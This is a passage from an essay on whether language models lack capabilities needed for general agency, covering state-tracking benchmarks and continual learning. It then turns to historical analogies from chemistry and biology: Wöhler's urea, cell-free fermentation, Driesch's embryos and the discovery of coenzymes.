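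*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests whether this helps in practice. Its benchmark, StateBench, gives a model a list of changes to several variables and asks for their final values. It has four levels:

1. The program sets each variable once and never changes it.
2. It overwrites variables with new values.
3. It changes a variable by adding to its current value.
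4. It swaps the values of variables, as in the cup problem.

The researchers first trained small networks on these tasks, with up to 256 changes. Transformers didn't fully learn the fourth level, even at the lengths they were trained on. Gated DeltaNet did, and it kept working on lists about ten times as long.

Olmo-3-Hybrid, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, combines attention with Gated DeltaNet layers of the more powerful kind. On the fourth level, both it and the plain transformer Olmo-3 did no better than chance at any length. The hybrid had the recurrence that transformers supposedly need, but general training on text hadn't taught it to use that recurrence for this task.

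### Does the limit show in deployed agents?

The researchers also tested four leading commercial models from 2026 on StateBench: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. All did well on the first two levels. On the third and fourth, their accuracy fell to chance once problems reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, or roughly several hundred to a few thousand changes. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants a model to predict what a long program will do just by reading it. Many of the short Python programs the researchers analysed involved the harder kind of tracking.

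The theorem doesn't explain this pattern. It predicts trouble at the fourth level, but the commercial models failed at the third too, which is within TC⁰. The same researchers proved that a transformer with an idealised form of attention can solve problems of that kind at any length. The commercial models are also reasoning models, which can in theory solve even the fourth level if they write down every change. A more likely explanation is that they make a mistake somewhere in a very long procedure, or don't write out every step, as happened with the Tower of Hanoi.

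Other evidence suggests that written steps can work in place of an internal state. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) had models track four letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps, writing the full arrangement each time. One written arrangement was then replaced with a different one to see whether the model would continue from the altered version. Larger models did so more often. GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 actions also suggests that a model can keep track of a situation for a long time, though a repetitive plan makes this easier.

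People still mistake a limit on one pass through a transformer for a limit on the whole system, although Schuurmans's work showed that the two differ. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the theoretical limits and noted that the best model had scored only 29.2 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. It attributed such low scores to the intrinsic difficulty of reasoning with exact rules. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of Tier 4, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). The theorems gave no reason to expect scores to stay low, because longer written reasoning relaxes the limits, as Yuan and colleagues had explained.

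An agent has even less need of an internal state, because it can often look up the state in its environment. *LEAPS* (2026) tests whether models can follow a changing software project by showing them the original files and a series of edits, then asking for a few lines of the final code. This is a good test of state tracking, but a working agent can just open the file. To track the shuffled cups, it can write a five-line program that gives the right answer after a million shuffles. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which tested 12 models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, argues that models should use tools for state tracking beyond a certain number of steps.

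The second premise therefore holds for a single pass but not for an agent, because an agent's output becomes part of its next input. This is a slow form of recurrence that runs through text and files. The slowness will matter most where a situation changes quickly and nothing records it, as when an agent has to follow a fast conversation between several people or control a machine in real time. There, a model with a good internal state could have a clear advantage over one that has to stop and write notes.

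## The argument that AI must learn on the job

Some critics think general agency requires continual learning, which means acquiring lasting new skills and knowledge during use. People do this all their lives, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. An agent can easily write down a fact, such as where the cups are kept, but skills are harder to write down.

### A video editor who never gets better

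The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to this view after spending more than a hundred hours building tools for his show (*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, 2025). He had language models tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks that involve only text, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. Worse, they didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things, thinking about what his audience liked and changing how they worked, but a model starts every session with the same abilities.

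He compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker's music. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

Patel noticed that models do learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs were bad, but once he had rewritten them it began to make good suggestions. It lost that understanding of his style when the session ended. Summaries didn't fully solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because its summary had left out the reason for the change.

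He thought machines might eventually learn on the job, and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human would. He also expected the change to be dramatic when it came, because copies of a model, unlike people, can pool what they learn in different jobs.

### Why fixed training might never be enough

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed argue that no amount of training in advance is enough. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis" as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep updating its approximation. Sutton dislikes the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning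 is continual.

Proponents of this argument are surely right that the world is too large for any training set to cover. No training set contains what a client said this morning, for example. But this shows only that an agent has to update something, which could be its notes rather than its weights.

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that notes cannot replace learning on the job. He distinguishes information, such as what is going on in a project, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about a subject. He says no system of notes could make a 15-year-old equal to the expert she would become after 20 years in a field.

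Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch, changing its weights over a million rounds of practice. Suppose someone trains a transformer to predict the program's moves, then freezes the transformer's weights. To imitate how the program improves, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of a million weight changes in a different network without changing its own. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where a learning process leads is to run it. In his view, a language model can imitate someone who has studied a branch of mathematics for a month, but it can't imitate the process of studying in a way that would extend to years spent building a new field.

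Byrnes's claim is narrow, and he says it doesn't imply that language models can't reach superintelligence. It applies only to models with frozen weights, so developers can avoid the problem by training a model on its own experience. He also accepts that a model can imitate a few learning steps within its context. Learning one employer's preferences probably takes far fewer steps than founding a science, so his argument is stronger against AI that works alone for decades than against an AI video editor.

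Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the underlying problem is how models learn. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours.

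One explanation for people's advantage is that evolution prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, as Moravec did, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have played a part. He reasonably infers that people have a better way of learning, and he treats this as evidence that engineers can find one too. The AI he hopes to build would resemble a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

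### Why new training overwrites old skills

The obvious remedy is to keep training a model while people use it. The difficulty is that a neural network keeps many skills in the same weights. Let $L_A$ be its error on an old task and $L_B$ its error on a new one. A training step on the new task changes the weights $w$ to $w - \eta\nabla L_B$, where the gradient $\nabla L_B$ is the direction in which the new task's error rises fastest and $\eta$ is the size of the step. The old task's error then changes by roughly

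$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B.$$

If the two tasks pull the weights in opposite directions, the dot product of their gradients is negative, and training on the new task increases the error on the old one. Ordinary training mixes examples of both tasks, so the old examples counteract this. A network that trains only on the new task can lose the old skill altogether, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

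One remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the training data for new ones. The brain may do something similar. In one theory, the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and the cortex learns it gradually, alongside other memories. Another remedy is to limit how much the weights that matter most for old tasks can change.

Such methods already work in industry. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on five years of data from Bosch, where programs had to predict maintenance needs across 25 product configurations. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives. However, predicting maintenance needs is a much narrower task than learning a whole job, as an agent would have to.

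Forgetting also seems less catastrophic in large networks. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that earlier research mostly used small ones. In wider networks, the gradients for different tasks are closer to perpendicular, which makes the product in the formula close to zero. Developers already train language models in several stages on very different material, and this wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the previous one.

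A network that trains for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Continual backpropagation addresses this problem more directly than it addresses forgetting. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues described it in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They had networks learn to tell apart one pair of image categories after another. With ordinary training, accuracy on a new pair fell in one case from 89 per cent early on to 77 per cent by the 2,000th pair. Their algorithm adds three steps to ordinary training:

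1. It estimates how useful each unit is from how active the unit is and how strong its outgoing connections are.
2. It protects new units until they have had time to become useful.
3. Every so often it replaces one of the least useful older units with a fresh one. The new unit's incoming weights are random and its outgoing weights are zero, so at first it doesn't affect the network's output.

This preserves the ability to learn, but a unit that looks useless now may still be needed for an old task. Sutton nevertheless calls forgetting "totally curable" using the ideas behind the algorithm. In 2024, Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood developed those ideas into a method that makes small changes to useful weights and larger, partly random changes to the rest. It reduced both forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn, but in networks far smaller than today's language models.

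### Long contexts, notes and retraining

Most companies keep a model's weights fixed after release and give it its past experience in other ways. The simplest is a very long context. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) sets out the argument for this approach. New employees often take six months to become productive, so if a model could keep six months of work in its context, its weights might not need to change.

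Keeping a long record of work in a model's context takes a lot of memory. According to Patel, Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. At his estimate of 2,000 words an hour, 1,000 hours of work would produce two million words and need about 640 gigabytes, counting one token per word. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so 1,000 hours of footage would need about 320 terabytes. Newer designs compress the stored data a great deal, but video editing is an especially hard case because video takes far more tokens per hour than text.

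Training, by contrast, compresses enormously. Llama's 70 billion weights of 16 bits each came from 15 trillion tokens, which leaves

$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times16}{15\times10^{12}} \approx 0.075\ \text{bits per token},$$

or about 35 million times less than the context stores. Patel thinks this compression is part of what learning is, since people get better at a job by keeping a few insights and not a transcript of every day.

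Notes and retrieval need much less memory. The agent writes down what seems important, and software later searches the notes and puts the relevant ones in its context. The agent may still leave out something it will need, or use a note badly. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes giving two models an irrelevant note about an apple. Claude ignored it, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. Newer models handle notes better, and the essay predicts that such methods will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

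Developers can also retrain models frequently. The best example on the market is Cursor Tab, a model in the Cursor code editor that suggests a programmer's next change. It learns from which suggestions people accept, across more than 400 million requests a day. This is continual learning, but of a single skill, for all users at once. In June, Patel knew of no product whose weights learned different things for different users. Current training methods need more data than one person's work provides, even though that work may teach a human assistant plenty.

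Researchers are trying to get more out of that data. In self-distillation, the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher has the record of a session in its context and the student doesn't. Training adjusts the student's weights to make its predictions match the teacher's:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

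Here $x$ is the task, $c$ the session record and $y$ the student's own attempt. $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are at each token $t$. The method doesn't need tasks that a computer can grade, so it is promising for jobs like editing. But the student can only be as good as the teacher, so if the model drew the wrong lesson from a session, training would make the mistake permanent.

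### How much data people and models need

Patel compared people with machines in another essay that month, *The data black hole at the center of AI*:

| What they learn | A person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million words by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| Driving | About 20 hours of practice | At least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the person's first 16 years as practice |
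| A practice problem | One or two attempts | Hundreds to thousands of attempts |

LeCun estimated that a child and a language model take in roughly the same amount of data, because he counted everything the child sees. Patel answers that blind and deaf people take in far less and are just as intelligent. He also disputes the suggestion that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training, arguing that the genome is far too small to hold the result. Its roughly three billion letters amount to less than a gigabyte, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Genes could still supply a good way of learning, which is close to what Sutskever suspects.

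Larger networks learn more from each example, but not nearly enough to close the gap. In 2022, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study fitted a language model's prediction error with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. If developers have divided their computing power between the two in the best way, the second term equals $\beta/\alpha$ times the third. An infinitely large network would have no second term, so it could reach the same error with less data. The saving is a factor of

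$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5$$

for the study's values of $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. By Patel's figures, people need at least 50,000 times less language than models do.

The gap is much smaller when a model learns within its context. GPT-6 Astra, for example, finished unfamiliar games in fewer actions than a typical successful player. Models need so much data mainly when they learn through their weights. Han and McClelland compared people with language models that received further training on the same new material, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*. The people generalised well, but the models mostly failed to, and prior expectations influenced the models more than the people.

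So a model doesn't retain what it learns quickly, and teaching it something lasting is slow. This is a more precise version of Patel's original complaint, and it explains why a company can teach a model a common task at great expense but struggles to teach it how one particular office works.

### Do agents improve with experience?

Several research teams have built tests of whether AI can learn on the job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave leading models series of related problems and measured how much they gained from experience, separately from their initial ability. The problems came from six fields, including software engineering, database queries and epidemic forecasting (*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, 2026). Agents often read too much into whatever they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems designed to manage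 memory did worse than agents that simply kept past experience in their context.

That result seems to conflict with the MemoryArena comparison, in which agents with an active memory did far better than those with only a long input. The two tests may measure different abilities. A good system for storing and retrieving facts helps when a task depends on a fact from an earlier session, but it doesn't help an agent work out a general lesson from ten examples.

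*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) more closely resembles a job. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks for 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent has to pass one level to unlock the next. The best system passed 47.7 per cent of levels and finished all five in 23.3 per cent of tasks.

Those scores are low, but they don't reveal how much the agents learned. Suppose an agent learned nothing and had the same chance $p$ of passing any level it reached. To finish 23.3 per cent of tasks it would need $p^5 = 0.233$, or $p \approx 0.75$. It would then pass

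$$\frac{p+p^2+p^3+p^4+p^5}{5} \approx 45\%$$

of all levels, which is close to the actual figure. If later levels are harder, a steady pass rate might still hide some learning. Only a comparison with agents that start each level without the earlier experience would separate the two.

Some people at the leading companies expected faster progress. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer. The results from June and October show little sign of one.

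In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel (2025) had also doubted that a human-like learner was close because AI companies were paying for training in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this training would be pointless if such a learner were coming soon. This is weak evidence, because a company can sell those skills now, so it has good reason to teach them even if a better learner is only two years away.

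### How much work depends on it

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Patel's original essay in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thought many of the problems had simple fixes. If a few paragraphs were enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could start every session with good examples. If summaries lost the reason for an improvement, the model could record it in a code comment, as programmers do. He also thought the saxophone comparison left out some advantages, since the teacher can send in exactly the same student as often as she likes, with hundreds of thousands of words of instructions and any tools she builds.

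Mowshowitz added that people are expensive to train too. In many jobs an employee takes years to become profitable, and American doctors need four years of medical school and about four more of residency after their first degree. A company that spent as much on adapting a model to one job might get much better results than Patel did. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought some further training would probably have solved the podcast tasks, but that nobody offered it as an easy-to-use feature.

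In 2025 Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning on the job usually limited AI systems, because they were often confused or bad at acting as agents. They have since become far less confused and far better agents, so a failure to learn on the job probably explains more of their remaining failures. But plenty of work requires little such learning. Accountants in different firms do many of the same tasks, and developers can spread the cost of teaching a model those tasks over billions of sessions.

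Patel hasn't withdrawn the complaint, although he now expects superintelligence by 2030. In a video from November 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he said that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". GPT-6's mathematical ability is strong evidence that a system can do very difficult work without continual learning. The complaint about video editing is based on one employer's experience, but Epoch AI was similarly disappointed when it tried models on its own work.

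However, GPT-6 may fail as an editor because it is bad at interpreting footage or judging what is funny, rather than because it can't learn. A human editor also knows nothing about the show on her first day. If she already does better than GPT-6 that day, the model lacks something other than months of experience.

### Six months against a new hire

A good test would therefore measure both how well people and agents perform at first and how much they improve. An employer could hire several people and set up several agents for the same job, such as editing a podcast. Everyone would get the same material and the same feedback from the same manager. Each month they would all do new assignments, which judges would mark without knowing who had done them.

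The test also needs agents that do the same assignments with no memory of previous months. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) uses this design on a smaller scale. It has five series of 100 tasks and compares agents that carry skills forward with agents that start afresh. Every agent in the test should use the same model version throughout, because otherwise an upgrade could look like learning.

Let $H_0$ and $H_6$ be the people's average scores at the start and after six months. Let $A_6$ be the score of the experienced agents after six months, and $F_6$ the score of the agents without memory on the same assignments. The agents' learning as a share of the people's is

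$$R = \frac{A_6 - F_6}{H_6 - H_0}.$$

If $R$ were close to 1 across many kinds of job, agents would be learning about as much as people, whether through notes or weights. If $R$ were close to 0 and the experienced agents still scored well below the people, Patel would be right about those jobs. But if the agents without memory already scored higher than people with six months' experience, a low $R$ would hardly matter to an employer.

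Another assignment could test Byrnes's distinction between information and knowledge. In the last month, the employer could ask for something with no precedent in anyone's notes, such as the show's first documentary. Half the experienced agents would have only their notes, while the other half would also have had their weights retrained on the six months of work. If the retrained agents did much better, that would support Byrnes's argument.

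## Missing ingredients in the history of biology

Most disputes about what AI lacks are unresolved, but chemists and biologists have settled several disputes of the same form, so we know whether the ingredient was really missing. Sometimes it was unnecessary, as with the vital force that many chemists thought living things needed to make their own substances. In other cases, an experiment kept failing because it lacked a real ingredient that nobody had identified.

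### Vital force and urea

In the early nineteenth century, chemists could make many mineral substances in the laboratory, but they obtained sugars, fats and other organic substances from plants and animals. These decomposed easily and were hard to analyze. One explanation was that living things made organic substances with a vital force that laboratories lacked.

According to a popular story, the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler disproved vitalism in 1828 by making urea, a waste product in urine, from inorganic materials. McGill University's *A Vital Force* still tells students that this "single experiment" destroyed the theory. In *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry* (2000), the historian Peter Ramberg traces how the story arose and shows that chemists at the time saw the experiment quite differently.

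Wöhler was trying to make a salt, ammonium cyanate, by combining cyanic acid with ammonia. As he explained in *On the Artificial Production of Urea* (1828), he got clear crystals that didn't behave like a salt. Caustic soda should have driven ammonia out of them, but it didn't. Their reaction with nitric acid reminded him of urea, so he ran the same tests on urea from urine and found that the two substances matched. He also compared a published analysis of urea with the composition he had calculated for ammonium cyanate containing some water. The analysis gave 46.65 per cent nitrogen and the calculation 46.78, and the other elements agreed about as well. In modern notation, the reaction is

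$$\mathrm{NH_4OCN} \rightarrow \mathrm{CO(NH_2)_2}.$$

Both sides of the reaction contain the same atoms in different arrangements. Chemists now call such substances isomers. Ramberg shows that Wöhler had planned the experiment as a small test of whether they exist. Wöhler never mentions a vital force in his paper, although he did describe his result as "the artificial production of an organic, indeed a so-called animal substance".

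Friedrich Wöhler boasted to his former teacher, the Swedish chemist Jakob Berzelius, that he could make urea without a kidney. In the same letter, he acknowledged that a believer in vital forces could object that the cyanic acid and ammonia came from organic material and that something organic had survived in them. Berzelius congratulated him and found it very odd that a salt should lose its salt-like nature so completely. Nine years later, Berzelius introduced the organic part of his chemistry textbook with 26 pages on how the organic world differs from the inorganic, in which he still included a vital force and didn't mention urea.

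Hermann Kolbe, a student of Wöhler's, avoided the objection about starting materials. In 1845 he made acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, from carbon disulphide, which chemists can make from carbon and sulphur. The historian Douglas McKie argued in 1944 that organic synthesis really began with Kolbe, and that anyone who thinks Wöhler drove vitalism out of chemistry "will believe anything". Others replied that an earlier chemist, Carl Scheele, had made cyanate and ammonia from mineral sources, so Wöhler could have avoided organic material.

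Kolbe helped to spread the urea story. Hermann Kopp had published a version in a history of chemistry in the 1840s, and Kolbe expanded it in his 1854 textbook, where he wrote that the barrier between organic and inorganic compounds no longer existed. He therefore redefined organic chemistry as the study of carbon compounds, as chemists still do. Ramberg thinks that Wöhler and the chemists who believed the story largely invented the sharp divide that his experiment was supposed to have removed. Ramberg checked 33 American textbooks from 1922 to 1996, and 30 of them mention the urea experiment.

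Synthesizing urea or acetic acid could not have refuted vitalism as a whole, because vitalism was a group of loosely connected beliefs that varied from one scientist to another. The historian Timothy Lipman pointed out in the 1960s that chemists distinguished organic substances from "organized" bodies such as a plant or an animal. Someone could accept that a chemist can make urea and still believe that only a vital force can make a kidney. The belief that only living things can make organic substances did give way over about thirty years, as chemists made more and more of them.

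### Fermentation without living cells

Chemists could now make some of the substances found in living things, but perhaps some processes still needed life. The best candidate was fermentation, in which yeast turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide:

$$\mathrm{C_6H_{12}O_6} \rightarrow 2\,\mathrm{C_2H_5OH} + 2\,\mathrm{CO_2}$$

The British biochemist Arthur Harden told the history of this dispute in *Alcoholic Fermentation* (second edition, 1914). In the 1830s three researchers, working separately, looked at yeast under the microscope and concluded that it was alive. Leading chemists ridiculed them. Wöhler and his friend Justus Liebig published a spoof in which yeast hatched into tiny animals shaped like distilling flasks, which ate sugar and excreted alcohol. Harden suspected that Liebig and Berzelius didn't want to hand an important reaction back to the vital force so soon after Wöhler's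 success with urea. (Harden evidently believed some of the legend himself.)

Liebig thought that yeast caused fermentation by decaying, and that its instability spread to the sugar and broke that down too. He compared this to an alloy of platinum and silver. Nitric acid dissolves silver but not platinum alone, yet it dissolves both metals in the alloy.

Louis Pasteur produced strong evidence against this theory from 1857 onwards. He grew yeast in a liquid made only of sugar, an ammonium salt and minerals, so at the start it contained none of the decaying matter that Liebig's theory required. He found that whenever sugar fermented, the yeast was growing or at least alive. Only about 95 per cent of the sugar turned into alcohol and carbon dioxide, and some of the rest went into the yeast. He concluded that fermentation does not happen without life.

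Later writers often present Pasteur as a vitalist and Liebig as his mechanist opponent, but *Looking Back* (2020), a history of enzymes, calls this inaccurate. Pasteur said he was "completely ignorant" of what split the sugar during fermentation. He neither accepted nor rejected the idea that yeast makes a substance that does it.

Others were already proposing such a substance. In 1833 chemists had extracted from sprouting barley an enzyme that turned starch into sugar outside the plant. In 1858 Moritz Traube argued that living things carry out every kind of fermentation with enzymes. He was right, but for nearly forty years nobody could extract an alcohol-making enzyme from yeast.

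The best reason to think that fermentation needed living cells was that attempts to produce it without them had failed. In 1846 a researcher called Lüdersdorff ground a gram of yeast for an hour and mixed it with sugar, and no gas appeared. An old lecture, *Fermentation*, describes his result and says that "no experiment could possibly be more conclusive". But when someone in Liebig's laboratory got the same result after six hours of grinding, critics pointed out that such long grinding in air might have damaged an enzyme as well as killing the cells. Pasteur tried grinding, freezing and shrinking the cells, and he also failed to get fermentation without living ones. In 1879 the botanist Carl von Nägeli used these failures to support a theory that only the living contents of a cell can pass on the molecular motion that breaks up sugar.

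Eduard Buchner succeeded in the 1890s, partly by luck. He and his brother Hans wanted the contents of yeast cells for medical experiments, and an assistant suggested a better way to squeeze them out. The juice spoiled quickly, so they added sugar to preserve it, and Buchner noticed that it was fermenting. In *Alcoholic Fermentation Without Yeast Cells* (1897), he gives the method:

1. Mix a kilogram of brewer's yeast with a kilogram of quartz sand and 250 grams of kieselguhr, a fine powdery rock.
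2. Grind the mixture until it becomes moist and soft.
3. Add water, wrap the paste in cloth and squeeze it at 400 to 500 atmospheres. Then grind and press what is left again.
4. Filter the juice, of which there should be about half a litre.

When Buchner added cane sugar, the juice began to give off carbon dioxide within an hour and continued for days. It didn't ferment milk sugar, which brewer's yeast can't ferment either.

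Living cells left in the juice could have caused the fermentation, so Buchner tested for them. The juice still fermented after he passed it through a filter fine enough to hold back yeast, and when he saturated it with chloroform. He looked for microbes under the microscope and found only clumps of protein. He also tried to grow microbes from the juice, but got too few to account for so much gas. He concluded that fermentation doesn't need "an apparatus as complicated as the yeast cell", and he named the active substance zymase.

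Several laboratories at first failed to get active juice, but succeeded once they understood the conditions better. Critics then suggested that the juice contained living fragments of cells. In reply, Harden cites yeast that had been dried and heated to 100 degrees for six hours, which could no longer grow but whose juice still fermented sugar. Chemists could also turn the juice into a powder with alcohol and ether, repeat the process, and still get fermentation. A living fragment that survived these treatments would be unlike anything else biologists call alive.

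Pasteur may have been unlucky in his choice of yeast. In 1911 the chemist Lebedeff found he could extract zymase just by soaking dried yeast in warm water. This usually worked well with yeast from Munich, but yeast from one Paris brewery gave no zymase, whatever he did. Harden thought Pasteur probably used a similar yeast, and that with a better one he might have made the discovery more than thirty years before Buchner.

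Buchner was right on the question in dispute, because a cell doesn't have to be alive, or even whole, for its contents to ferment sugar. But his juice came from cells, so he hadn't shown that fermentation can happen without life ever having been involved. He also underestimated how complicated zymase was. According to *The vast landscape of carbohydrate fermentation in prokaryotes* (2024), he took it for a single enzyme, and biochemists spent decades separating the many enzymes that carry out fermentation.

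### Driesch's divided sea urchins

Vitalists still had a good argument from the way embryos develop. The German embryologist Hans Driesch opposed vitalism until his own experiments changed his mind.

At the time, August Weismann had a mechanical theory of how one egg produces many kinds of cell. As Churchill explains in *From Machine-Theory to Entelechy*, Weismann thought the nucleus distributes its hereditary material unequally as the egg divides, so that different cells receive different instructions. Wilhelm Roux seemed to confirm something similar in 1888, when he killed one of a frog embryo's first two cells with a hot needle and the other cell grew into half an embryo.

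In 1891 Driesch tried a similar experiment on sea urchins, shaking two-cell embryos until the cells separated. At first each cell divided as it would have in a whole embryo. By evening one had become an open hemisphere of about 200 cells, and Driesch expected it to form half a larva. By morning the hemisphere had closed into a small sphere, which developed into a complete but small larva. He then squeezed other embryos between glass plates as they divided, which rearranged their nuclei. These also became normal larvae, which could hardly have happened if each nucleus carried instructions for only one part of the body.

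The American biologist Thomas Hunt Morgan showed in 1895 why Roux had seen something different. He repeated the frog experiment but turned some of the eggs over after killing one cell. The surviving cell could produce a whole embryo, probably because turning the egg let its contents rearrange. When he left the egg alone, the cell produced half an embryo, as in Roux's experiment.

Driesch first explained his results mechanically. In his 1894 theory, every nucleus keeps a complete set of hereditary material. The rest of the cell determines which signals reach the nucleus, and the nucleus responds by releasing chemicals that change the cell or affect its neighbours. A cell's fate therefore depends on where it is in the embryo. This was a remarkably good guess, but it didn't satisfy Driesch. He thought it explained each step but not why the steps together reliably produce a sea urchin. He compared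 himself to someone who wanders onto a pier where people have just started building a ship, and who can't see how the scattered parts are related until he knows what they are for.

In 1899 Driesch declared himself a vitalist. A sea urchin embryo can be cut in two and leave two complete embryos. He argued that no machine could be divided this way and still work, so something other than a machine must direct the embryo's development. He called this directing factor entelechy, a term from Aristotle that Psi Encyclopedia's *Hans Driesch* explains as having one's goal in oneself.

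Driesch's argument works against a machine whose plan is the arrangement of its parts, such as a clock. It fails if every part carries the whole plan and can detect its own position, and Driesch had come close to describing embryos this way in his 1894 theory. Experimenters also couldn't test entelechy, because a defender could credit it when an embryo recovered from an injury and presumably blame an obstacle when the embryo didn't.

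The British biologist Lewis Wolpert showed in 1969 how simple the mechanism could be. Suppose the cells at one end of a strip of tissue keep a substance at concentration $c_0$, the cells at the other end keep it at zero, and it diffuses freely in between. In a strip of length $L$, the concentration at distance $x$ from the first end settles at

$$c(x) = c_0\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right).$$

If cells become one type where the concentration is above two thirds of $c_0$ and another type where it is below, the boundary lies at $x = L/3$. If the strip is cut to half its length and both ends form again, the boundary is still a third of the way along, so the whole pattern shrinks in proportion, as it did in Driesch's larvae.

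Real embryos use many interacting signals, so this is only a sketch of what happens in a sea urchin, but it is enough to refute the claim that no physical system could do what the embryo does. Biologists gradually stopped using the idea of entelechy as they found the signals, though no single experiment disproved it. In 1924, for example, Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold moved a small piece of one newt embryo into another, where it caused the cells around it to help form a second body.

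### The two halves of yeast juice

Buchner had shown that fermentation doesn't need a living cell. Arthur Harden and William Young then found that zymase alone isn't enough to cause it.

Boiling yeast juice destroys the enzyme zymase, so boiled juice can't ferment anything. Yet when Harden and Young added boiled juice to fresh juice, the mixture produced much more alcohol and carbon dioxide than fresh juice alone. The boiled juice must have contained something that helped fermentation and survived the heat. In 1905 they began to publish experiments in which they separated this substance from the enzyme. They forced fresh juice at a pressure of 50 atmospheres through a layer of gelatin, which held back large molecules such as proteins and let small ones through.

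The liquid that came through the filter never fermented sugar, and the sticky brown residue left behind fermented little or none. A mixture of the two was almost as active as the original juice. Boiled juice worked in place of the filtered liquid, as the table shows.

| Residue | Carbon dioxide from the residue and sugar | Carbon dioxide after adding boiled juice |
|---|---|---|
| 25 c.c., washed | 0.4 c.c. | 268 c.c. |
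| 1 gram, washed and dried, in 15 c.c. of liquid | 0 c.c. | 108 c.c. |
| 1 gram, washed and dried, in 25 c.c. of liquid | 0 c.c. | 364 c.c. |

Harden and Young knew that fermentation also requires phosphate, which passes through the filter. They added phosphate alone to test whether that was all the residue lacked, but the residue still didn't ferment. They also let some juice stand before boiling it, so that its own enzymes could act on it. This juice contained plenty of phosphate, but it no longer revived the residue. So a second substance was involved, and they called it the coenzyme.

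The juice gradually destroyed the coenzyme. Three small doses of boiled juice, added one after another to an inactive residue, produced 8.2, 6 and 6 cubic centimetres of gas. Each dose allowed a little fermentation, which then stopped until the next dose.

In 1914 Harden knew several ways to destroy the coenzyme, but practically its only known chemical property was that it made fermentation possible. That sounds very much like a vital force, but Harden could remove the coenzyme, put it back and measure the difference, and he could rule out substances it might have been. Nobody had done any of this with a vital force or an entelechy.

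In the 1930s, chemists worked out the structure of its main component, a small molecule now called NAD that carries hydrogen from one reaction to another. NAD has no special living quality and can be stored in a bottle.

### Animals that died on a complete diet

The body can make NAD from the vitamin niacin. Researchers discovered vitamins much as they discovered the coenzyme, by purifying something until it stopped working.

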